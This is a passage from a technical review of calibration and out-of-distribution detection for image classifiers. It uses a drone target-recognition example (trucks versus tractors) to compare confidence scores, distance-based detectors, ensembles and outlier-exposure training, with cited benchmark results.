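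In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested ways to improve calibration under real changes of conditions, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. For single networks, adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set improved calibration under the new conditions but often worsened it in the original ones. About one texture image for every ten ordinary images worked well. For ensembles, the added images often worsened calibration in both conditions. The objects in the tests still belonged to known classes, so these results don't establish that texture images would help a classifier reject unfamiliar objects such as tractors.

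Results on overhead imagery are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested simple classifiers that used features from 16 existing networks to label satellite and aerial scenes. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five levels of simulated cloud and 15% at the fifth. At the third level, temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce the average ECE, which went from 40.0% to 40.3% for networks pretrained on overhead imagery and from 24.1% to 25.1% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents a range of possible functions instead of one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

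Lehmann and colleagues also tested a reject option, which lets the classifier abstain. On clear images, withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy. The benefit shrank to nothing as conditions worsened, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. These tests used whole scenes rather than individual vehicles, simulated the cloud, and trained only the final classifier, but they are still closer to a drone's view than ImageNet is. Hekler and colleagues found that their results on web photographs transferred poorly to medical images, so good calibration on everyday photographs is weak evidence about aerial targets.

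### The US Air Force targeting experiment

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a military example of overconfidence from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who was the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the article in its 13 December news digest.

The testers first gave an experimental target recognition program data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. They then switched to a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although it was confident that it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

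If the 90% was the program's average confidence, the gap was about 65 percentage points. Both figures are a speaker's round numbers, and the article gives neither the number of images nor how the testers measured confidence. The experiment is therefore a useful illustration but a poor basis for estimating how often such failures occur.

The program failed on a familiar class of object when the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed. The experiment did not measure how the program would have classified a tractor or any other unfamiliar object.

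Temperature scaling on the original images would probably not have prevented the failure, because the program performed well on them, which gave little reason to lower its confidence. Labelled images taken from above could have revealed the problem, and fitting a higher temperature on them could have reduced the program's stated confidence without changing its wrong answers. Such images may also be scarce. Defense One reports that armed forces often have plenty of data of one type but very little from other views, and that pictures of foreign missiles are harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

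### Calibration in object detectors

A detection is correct only if it names the right class and its box overlaps the real object closely enough. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) explains that developers who can see only a detector's output can't calibrate it for the objects it misses. They can only compare the confidence of the reported boxes with the share that are correct. A detector could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the trucks in a field.

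The same confidence score can also correspond to different accuracy for boxes of different sizes. Suppose a detector reports equal numbers of large and small boxes with a confidence of 0.8, and 90% of the large boxes and 70% of the small ones are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the detector appears calibrated. When a drone flies higher, most vehicles look small, and only about 70% of the boxes scored 0.8 are correct. A single temperature can't fix this, because the small boxes need lower confidence and the large ones need higher. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for errors that depend on a box's position.

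The 2020 method addresses both problems by including the box's centre, width and height in the correction. This can change the order in which a detector ranks its boxes, and *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) notes that such corrections can therefore affect detection performance. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that a confidence bias linked to the box reduces a detector's expected performance. Correcting it improved mean average precision, the standard measure of detector accuracy, by up to 0.6 points without extra data or training.

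*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used outside their original setting, reports that they often become overconfident or underconfident, and that the calibration error can vary by class, object size or image region. This error is hard to correct without labelled images from the new setting, which a drone crew may not have before a flight.

One possible remedy is to use information beyond the confidence and the box. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested corrections for 3D detectors, which locate objects in space. The corrections worked better in almost all cases when they also used density, a measure of how typical an object is of the training data. For classifiers, Roschewitz and colleagues got less consistent results from a related method that adjusts the temperature for each image according to its distance from known examples. It helped substantially with mammograms,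 had little effect on many other datasets and sometimes made calibration worse.

### Uses of calibrated confidence

For familiar objects in familiar conditions, calibration makes the classifier's confidence useful to an operator. If the software labels 40 familiar vehicles with 90% confidence each, the operator can expect about four of the labels to be wrong. If a vehicle is half hidden by trees and the software reports 55% for "truck" and 40% for "artillery", the operator can see that it could well be either. Guo and colleagues note that calibrated confidence is also easier to combine with other probabilistic models, so a drone's software could weigh the classifier's output against evidence from another sensor.

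A person can also use confidence to rank familiar objects and check the least certain first. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order when there are two classes. With more classes it can reorder some objects, but the ranking still comes mainly from the original network. The ranking is of little use for unfamiliar objects. For example, the tractor, at 82%, would rank as less doubtful than the half-hidden truck, at 55%.

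## Scoring unfamiliarity with a trained network

A classifier that labels a tractor "truck" with 97.6% confidence may still have computed values that distinguish the tractor from trucks. Post-hoc scores use such values to measure familiarity without retraining the network. They differ mainly in their inputs, which may be the logits, the features used to compute the logits, or the outputs of several networks.

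### Scores from the logits

*SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between post-hoc scores, describes the maximum softmax probability as the earliest and still the most cited. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2017. It is simply the confidence in the leading class:

s_MSP = max_k p_k

The tractor scores 0.976 and the half-hidden truck only 0.55, so any threshold that rejects the tractor also rejects the truck.

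*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this confusion between doubtful and unfamiliar objects by testing 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 90.7% for separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones, but 67.7% for separating them from misclassified familiar ones. This fault is less serious for a drone than it seems, since rejecting a tank mislabelled "truck" also prevents an error.

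Entropy uses all the confidences instead of only the highest:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the confidence and highest when every class has an equal share, which gives 1.10 for three classes. The familiarity score is −H. Suppose two vehicles both receive 55% for "truck". The first also receives 40% for "artillery" and 5% for "tank", so its entropy is 0.85. The second receives 22.5% for each of the other classes, so its entropy is 1.00. The maximum softmax probability is the same for both. The tractor's entropy is only 0.13, so this score also rates it as very familiar.

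Both scores start from softmax confidences, which don't depend on the overall level of the logits. The energy score does:

s_energy = ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this number.) For the tractor's logits of 2, 6 and 1, the exponentials sum to 413.5, so the score is 6.02. For logits of −8, −4 and −9, it is −3.98. Softmax gives 97.6% for "truck" in both cases, but a threshold of zero on the energy score would reject the second object. Resembling two known classes also doesn't lower an object's energy score. With logits of 6, 6 and 1, the highest confidence is only 49.8%, but the energy score rises to 6.70.

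The tractor still passes, because a real truck with the same logits also scores 6.02. Dietterich and Guyer found that the highest logit responds weakly to new features. The energy score has the same problem, because that logit usually dominates the sum.

The level of the logits is also less informative in some networks than in others. In *DAVIS* (2026), one small ImageNet network had an average FPR95 of 80.5% with the energy score and 67.1% with the maximum softmax probability. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared the two scores on 44 ImageNet networks and found almost no difference on average (53.0% and 52.7%), but there were large differences in both directions on individual networks. The energy score lowered the FPR95 from 46.5% to 33.7% for one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, but raised it from 61.4% to 90.9% for ConvNeXt-B,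 a convolutional network.

Krumpl and colleagues trace some of this variation to training methods that improve accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images. These methods can squeeze the highest logits into a narrower range, so the logits for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

### Distance from the training examples

Other scores use the features from which the last layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an object's features lie from the average features of each class, relative to how much the features normally vary. Müller and Hein write the distance to class k as

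d_k(x) = (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k)

and the score as

s_Maha = −min_k d_k(x)

where φ(x) is the object's list of features, μ_k is the average list for class k in the training data, and C is the covariance matrix. This matrix records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. All the classes share one matrix.

In an invented example with two features, the average truck is at (5, 2) and the average tank is at (1, 8). The first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. The distance is the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

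| Object | Features | Straight-line distance to average truck | Mahalanobis distance to average truck | Mahalanobis distance to average tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck from an unusual angle | (8, 2) | 3 | 2.25 | 156.25 |
| Tractor | (5, 4) | 2 | 16 | 68 |

The tractor is closer to the average truck in straight-line distance than the real truck is. But trucks vary a lot in the first feature and little in the second, so the tractor's Mahalanobis distance is about seven times the truck's. A threshold of −10 on the score would accept the truck and reject the tractor.

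The k-nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that each class forms one cloud around an average. It is the negative distance from the object to its kth nearest training example:

s_kNN = −‖φ(x) − φ_(k)‖

Suppose the nearest training examples are trucks at (3, 2), (5, 1.5) and (7, 2.5). With k = 1, the score is the distance to the nearest example, which is 1.1 for the new truck and 2.5 for the tractor, so the truck looks more familiar. With k = 2, the score is the distance to the second-nearest example, which is 3.0 for the truck and 2.5 for the tractor, so the tractor looks more familiar. Real training sets are much denser, but the choice of k still matters. The software also has to store the training features.

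*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that distance scores make some errors that refining the distance can't fix. The network may never have learned features that separate the unfamiliar object from the known classes. Even if it has, the best way to measure distance depends on the unfamiliar objects, which the developer doesn't have. In the invented example, a combine harvester at (9, 2) differs from trucks in the feature that the formula gives less weight, so its Mahalanobis distance is only 4 and the threshold that rejects the tractor accepts it.

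### The gain from normalising features

The Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and badly on others with similar accuracy. Müller and Hein traced this difference mainly to the norm of the features, which is the feature vector's distance from zero. For example, features of (6, 2) have a norm of √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same spread. With hundreds of features, the feature norms within a class should then be nearly equal. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, they varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with small feature norms had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar, so the score accepted many unfamiliar images. Plain black and other single-colour images often passed for this reason.

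The remedy is to divide each list of features by its norm, in training images and new images alike:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Normalisation scales each feature vector to length 1, so (6, 2) and (3, 1) both become (0.95, 0.32) and only the proportions between features count. On NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images from which its makers removed ImageNet classes by hand, normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across all 44 networks and five test sets, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, the lowest for any score in the comparison. The score was also tested on 17 simple synthetic patterns, where accepting at least 10% of a pattern's images counted as failure. For three networks, it failed on 5, 10 and 14 patterns before normalisation and on none afterwards.

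Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. With a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, the rejected 5% came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and from 728 after it. This matters on a drone, because a score could keep 95% of familiar objects overall and still reject most of one class, such as artillery.

The method discards any information in the norm. It did not help on three of the 44 networks, and in two of those the norms already behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. Otherwise, discarding the norm usually loses little, because unfamiliar objects don't have consistently stronger or weaker features than familiar ones. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) applies the same score to the boxes of an object detector.

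A related version, the relative Mahalanobis score, fits one more Gaussian to all the training images together and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to the nearest class. This reduces the penalty for an object that is unusual in ways unrelated to its class. The score is intended for unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes.

### Adding an "unknown" class

OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds an "unknown" class after training and moves part of each of the highest logits to it. The method treats an image's logits as the coordinates of a point. For each known class, the developer averages the points of the training images that the network classified correctly, then measures each point's distance from the average. The largest distances, perhaps the top 20, show how far a real member of the class can be from the average.

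The developer fits a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that statisticians often use for extreme values. For a new object at distance d from the class average, the fitted curve gives

w(d) = 1 − e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

where τ, λ and κ set the curve's starting point, width and shape, and w is zero if d is below τ. A value near 1 means that the object lies farther out than almost any training example of the class. OpenMax then changes the logits:

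z′_k = z_k × (1 − r_k w_k)

z_unknown = Σ_k z_k r_k w_k

The factor r_k is 1 for the leading class, smaller for the next few and 0 for the rest. A softmax over the changed logits and the new "unknown" logit gives the final confidences. The software rejects the object if "unknown" has the highest confidence, or if the winning class's confidence is below a threshold.

Suppose only the leading class's logit is adjusted, and the tractor's distance from the average truck gives w = 0.7. The truck logit falls from 6 to 1.8, and "unknown" receives the other 4.2. With logits of 2 for tank and 1 for artillery, the confidence is 80.5% in "unknown" and 7.3% in "truck". If the tractor's logits are closer to those of the average truck and w is 0.2, the confidence is 90.0% in "truck" and only 2.5% in "unknown".

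OpenMax therefore depends on whether the network produces an unusual pattern of logits for tractors. It also uses only one average per class, although a single class can form several separate clusters, as Geng and colleagues illustrate with handwritten digits. If pickups and heavy lorries both count as trucks, their average may lie where no real truck does, and some ordinary trucks will be far from it.

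ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, also adds a logit for unfamiliarity but computes it from the features. Training features vary mostly in a limited number of directions. If the points lay near a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, for instance, an object's residual would be its height above or below the sheet. ViM multiplies the length of this residual by a constant α to obtain the virtual logit:

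z_v = α‖r(x)‖

s_ViM = −e^(z_v) / (e^(z_v) + Σ_k e^(z_k))

The developer sets α so that the average virtual logit on training images equals their average highest logit. If that average is 6, a typical truck with logits of 2, 6 and 1 has a virtual logit of about 6, and the fraction is 49%. A tractor with the same logits but twice the residual has a virtual logit of 12, and the fraction is 99.7%. ViM can thus reject an object whose logits match a truck's exactly, which no score based on the logits alone can do. If the tractor's unusual parts produce no feature, or only features that also vary among trucks, its residual is ordinary and ViM does not reject it.

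### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble's average confidence can serve as a familiarity score, but the disagreement between its separately trained networks adds something that one network can't provide. A common measure is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the individual answers:

I = H(average p) − average H(p)

The table applies it to three invented cases.

| Object | Networks' answers | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
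|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden vehicle | All give 50% "truck", 50% "artillery" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wreck | Half give 100% "truck", half 100% "artillery" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tractor | All give 97.6% "truck" | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

The networks' average output is the same for the half-hidden vehicle and the wreck. For the half-hidden vehicle, each network splits its probability between classes. For the wreck, each network gives one class a high probability, but the class differs from network to network. This disagreement suggests that the training images did not settle how to classify an object like the wreck, which is a reason to treat it as unfamiliar.

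The networks in the ensemble don't disagree about the tractor, because they all learned from the same images that wheels and a cab separate trucks from tanks. An ensemble can reveal only errors that vary from one training run to another. This fits the test on DNA sequences by Ovadia and colleagues, in which even ensembles gave many confident wrong answers.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen features to zero in each pass, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times and measures how much the answers vary.

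In the earlier example, the wheels contributed 3 to the tractor's "truck" logit of 6. If one pass removes that feature and the other logits stay the same, the confidence in "truck" falls from 97.6% to 66.5%. If another pass removes the cab instead, it falls to 80.8%. (Real implementations also rescale the remaining features.) The confidence would vary just as much for a real truck that the network recognises by the same two features, so the variation shows how much an answer depends on a few features but not whether they belong to a truck or a tractor. All the passes also share one set of weights, so they tend to repeat one another's mistakes more than separately trained networks do. Like an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout multiplies the computation for each image.

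### Results on far and near objects

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that runs many scores on the same networks and images. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), called image sets near if they differed from the training data only in their classes, and far if they also looked obviously different. For ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead grouped the sets by how difficult they were for existing scores, so part of the performance gap between near and far sets on ImageNet follows from how they were defined.

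The table gives their AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ASH, which the table includes for comparison, removes weak features and rescales the rest before computing the energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
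| OpenMax | 87.6% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On ImageNet's far sets, ASH, ViM and nearest neighbours were all clearly better than the maximum softmax probability. On its near sets, ViM and nearest neighbours were worse than the maximum softmax probability, and ASH was only about two points better. On CIFAR-10, ASH was the weakest score in the table.

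Newer networks perform better overall, and the choice of score matters more. The next table shows Müller and Hein's FPR95 results for two networks, averaged over the same two near and three far sets. Both networks were trained on a larger collection of labelled photographs before ImageNet.

| Score | SwinV2-B, near | SwinV2-B, far | ConvNeXtV2-B, near | ConvNeXtV2-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 56% | 35% | 51% | 27% |
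| Energy | 43% | 30% | 39% | 19% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 70% | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| ViM | 63% | 18% | 37% | 12% |
| Mahalanobis | 70% | 23% | 42% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 47% | 13% | 35% | 12% |

For far objects, the normalised Mahalanobis score was best or tied for best on both networks. For near objects, it was best on ConvNeXtV2-B, but the energy score beat it on SwinV2-B. Even in the best near-object result, about one in three unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

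Objects that closely resemble a known class are harder still. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that showed an object outside all 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested eight supervised networks with 21 post-hoc scores each, and the best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%. With ResNet-50, even the best score had an FPR95 of 80.2%.

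The same paper compares test sets using one strong network, EVA02-L, and the best-performing score for each set. The FPR95 was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images. Human checkers had accepted the new images when ImageNet was built, so the objects in them are unusually deceptive, and an average tractor may be easier to reject. But Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the score for each set after seeing the results, an advantage a developer wouldn't have. A variant of the Mahalanobis score was best for six of the eight networks, often by a small margin.

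All these tests treat only ordinary images of the known classes as familiar. When Zhang and colleagues also counted blurred, restyled and newly collected images of those classes as familiar, AUROC on ImageNet's near sets fell by more than ten points for most scores. For the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

### Why no score wins everywhere

Each score relies on a particular pattern in the network's numbers, and training determines whether that pattern is there. Krumpl and colleagues measured how much different factors contributed to the variation in AUROC across 56 networks and 21 scores. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation. The match between network and score accounted for another 21%, far more than either the network or the score alone. When the near images, on which all the scores performed poorly, were excluded, the match accounted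 for 33%.

ASH had the highest AUROC of any post-hoc score on the ImageNet sets in OpenOOD v1.5, where the main network was an ordinary ResNet-50. But a version of ASH had an average FPR95 of 90.7% on the 44 networks in the 2025 comparison, which is close to useless. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted most post-hoc scores to convolutional networks such as ResNets, and Krumpl and colleagues found that several leading scores did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50.

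A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this either. Among the 56 networks, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The strongest training methods improved the classification of familiar images but didn't make unfamiliar ones easier to detect.

The choice of test images can also change the ranking. The Gram score, which compares statistics of the features in every layer with those of the training images, had an AUROC of only 61.7% on near ImageNet sets in OpenOOD v1.5, but Krumpl and colleagues ranked it second of 21 on average. Their tests included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, synthetic patterns and everyday photographs, which may explain part of the difference. A drone over farmland is more likely to encounter tractors than handwritten digits, so a ranking that includes such images could favour the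 wrong score for that use.

For networks trained with newer methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using scores based on distances or feature statistics, or testing several scores on the network the developer will use. Such a test needs examples of unfamiliar objects. If a score rejects tractors on one network, that is little evidence that it will reject combine harvesters, or that it will still reject tractors after the network is retrained.

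## Training a network to reject unknown objects

A familiarity score can use only the features and logits that a network already computes. If no feature separates tractors from trucks, developers have to change the training. Most methods add outliers, which are training examples that belong to none of the known classes. Outliers can teach a network to reject tractors and cows, but the developers' choice of outliers affects whether it also learns to reject a combine harvester or a burnt-out bus.

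### An "other" class

The simplest method adds one more class, usually called the background class, for all the outliers. Suppose developers add pictures of tractors and cows to this class, and the tractor then has logits of 2 for tank, 6 for truck, 1 for artillery and 9 for "other". The confidence in "truck" falls from 97.6% to 4.7%, and "other" receives 95.1%. A combine harvester also has wheels and a cab but shares only some of the tractor's other parts. If its "other" logit is 5 and its remaining logits are the same as the tractor's, the classifier still labels it "truck", with 71.8% confidence.

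Geng and colleagues call classes like the tractor "known unknowns", because they supply negative examples in training, and classes like the combine harvester "unknown unknowns". Mahdavi and Carvalho consider it impractical to anticipate and train on every unknown object, so some classes will always be unknown unknowns.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, point out that a background class works only if the outliers used in training represent everything the network will later have to reject. They note that most academic datasets for object detection meet this condition by construction, but the real world may not. A background class also requires the network to place all unfamiliar objects in one region of its feature space, however little they have in common. For example, if trucks are a known class and tractors and cows are not, the network has to group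 tractors with cows, even though a tractor shares more features with a truck.

### Training towards an even output

Dhamija and colleagues avoid the extra class. Their entropic open-set loss trains the network to divide its confidence evenly among the known classes when it sees an outlier:

L(x) = −ln p_c, for a familiar image of class c

L(x) = −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k, for an outlier

where K is the number of known classes. With logits of 2, 6 and 1, the loss is only 0.02 if the image is a truck but 3.02 if it is a tractor used as an outlier. The tractor's loss reaches its minimum, 1.10, when all three classes have a confidence of one third. Training can get there only by weakening the link between the tractor's features and the "truck" logit, or by learning features that counteract it.

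A second version, the Objectosphere loss, also controls the norm of the features, ‖F(x)‖. It adds one of two penalties:

λ × max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)², for a familiar image

λ × ‖F(x)‖², for an outlier

The constant ξ is the target minimum norm for familiar images, and λ weights the penalty. With ξ = 10 and λ = 1, a familiar truck with a norm of 6 adds 16 to the loss, a truck with a norm of 12 adds nothing, and an unfamiliar tractor with a norm of 4 adds 16. Ordinary networks don't consistently produce features with smaller norms for unfamiliar objects, but this loss trains them to, at least for the outliers. The softmax confidence multiplied by the norm can then serve as a familiarity score.

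Dhamija and colleagues tested the losses on objects that were not among the training outliers. One network learned handwritten digits, with Latin letters as outliers, and then had to reject Devanagari characters. Another learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with half of CIFAR-100's groups of classes as outliers, and then had to reject the other half, as well as images of house numbers. The table gives the share of familiar images that each network accepted and classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the unfamiliar ones.

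| Training | Digits against Devanagari | CIFAR-10 against the other CIFAR-100 groups | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Background class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere loss, score multiplied by norm | not reported | 43.3% | 54.5% |

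Training with outliers helped greatly with Devanagari characters, which are handwritten, like the letters used in training. It helped less with the held-out CIFAR-100 groups, where even the best method lost more than half of the familiar images. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training, so a network can become better at rejecting one kind of unfamiliar object but worse at rejecting another.

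Of these tests, the one with held-out CIFAR-100 groups is closest to the combine harvester case. A combine harvester probably resembles a tractor more than one CIFAR-100 group resembles another, so tractor pictures might help more than the table suggests. Training is less likely to help with a burnt-out bus, which looks more like a truck than like a tractor or a cow.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. Dhamija and colleagues found that the digit network learned to reject CIFAR photographs when trained with letters as outliers, but did not learn to reject letters when trained with CIFAR photographs. The photographs were so unlike digits that the network could reject them without learning the features that define a digit. By the same reasoning, training a truck classifier to reject tractors may help it reject cows, but training it to reject cows is unlikely to help it reject tractors.

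### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied the same idea with much larger and more varied collections of outliers. Their objective is

E_known[−ln p_y(x)] + λ × E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x′)]

where x is a familiar image of class y, x′ is an outlier, E stands for an average, and λ was 0.5 for images. The outlier term is identical to that in the entropic loss. The researchers took trained classifiers and trained them for a few more rounds with this objective. The CIFAR networks used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, and the others used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the test images from the outliers and didn't tune the method to any test set.

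The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on some of their tests.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |
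| 365 types of scene | ImageNet objects | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| 365 types of scene | 69 other types of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

Far objects became easier to reject in every case shown, but results on near objects varied widely. The network with 365 scene types barely improved on 69 new types, and the CIFAR-100 network barely improved on CIFAR-10. The network with 200 ImageNet classes improved greatly on 800 others. Its outliers came from the same parent collection as the test images, which may account for part of the gain. A shared source can't be enough on its own, though, because CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 network's outliers also share one.

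The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the classifier finds more of the unfamiliar images with fewer false alarms. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. Cutting the set of web images to 50,000 also made little difference. A developer whose outlier images show only tractors and cows would therefore probably gain more from adding buses, sheds and other farm machines than from adding thousands more tractor pictures. Variety could stop helping at a quite different point for aerial images.

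Outliers that resemble the known classes are useful in training because the network has fewer easy cues for telling them from those classes. But in one experiment, giving more weight to difficult outliers made the network better at rejecting the hardest unfamiliar images and slightly worse at rejecting noise. Training on a mixture of similar and dissimilar outliers seems safer than training on either alone.

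The method raised the error rate on familiar CIFAR-10 images only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and the finished network needs no extra computation to run, which matters on a small drone. It also works with separate sigmoid scores like those in many YOLO detectors. In a CIFAR-10 test with such scores, it raised the average AUROC from 88.8% to 97.1%. Classifiers with a "reject" class did worse than those trained to give even outputs, even when they used the same sort of outliers.

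Outlier exposure also corrects part of what temperature scaling leaves uncorrected. In a CIFAR-10 test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, a calibration error similar to the ECE was 19.4% with temperature scaling alone and 9.3% with outlier exposure as well. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced it further by rescaling the confidence so that an even output counts as zero:

p′ = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

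With three classes, this turns a confidence of one third into 0 and leaves 100% unchanged. The ranking of objects by confidence stays the same.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that developers have to scrape, curate or download the outliers used in training. If a scraped set of outlier images still contains trucks, training on it lowers the network's confidence on trucks. Developers also have to decide before training whether a borderline object, such as a burnt-out truck, counts as a truck or an outlier.

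### Synthetic outliers

Developers can also generate outliers, which helps when pictures of unfamiliar objects are scarce, but simple methods work poorly. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at rejecting new objects.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared real outliers with those from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Lee and colleagues designed the GAN in 2018 to generate images near the boundaries between known classes. On CIFAR-10, training with these images raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training with real outliers raised it to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the average rose from 67.2% to 69.3% and then to 77.9%. GANs of that type couldn't reliably generate larger images,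 so the comparison doesn't show how useful newer generators would be.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a network to reject unfamiliar objects without using pictures of them. During training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to each known class in the network's feature space, draws many points from each distribution and keeps the least likely ones as virtual outliers. An extra loss trains the network to separate these outliers from familiar objects by their energy scores.

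The earlier two-feature example shows the limits of VOS. Virtual outliers might lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 12 from the average truck. The tractor, at 16, lies beyond them and should receive a low familiarity score, but the combine harvester, at 4, lies among points that VOS treats as ordinary trucks. Training may move these features, but virtual outliers contain no information about what a combine harvester looks like.

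A text-to-image generator could supply that information. A developer could request pictures of combine harvesters and burnt-out buses from above, in any season, and use them for outlier exposure. This fills only the gaps the developer has thought of. The network might also learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the objects, as the retrained ImageNet network of Nguyen and colleagues apparently did. Only tests on real photographs of objects held out of training can show whether the network has learned to reject unknown objects.

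Any of these methods can be checked by leaving some outlier classes out of training and testing the network on them. Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing the settings of their loss by training on half of the outlier classes and testing on the rest. For a drone's classifier, developers could leave out all combine harvesters, then all buses, and measure how many the network accepts each time. The results would apply to those objects and similar ones, but the developers would still have to judge which objects are similar enough.

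### Improving accuracy on the known classes

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether special training is necessary. They trained networks with three methods on small image datasets with some classes held out, and compared each network's accuracy on the known classes with its AUROC for rejecting the held-out ones. The correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On ImageNet, with networks of many designs, it was 0.88 for unfamiliar classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

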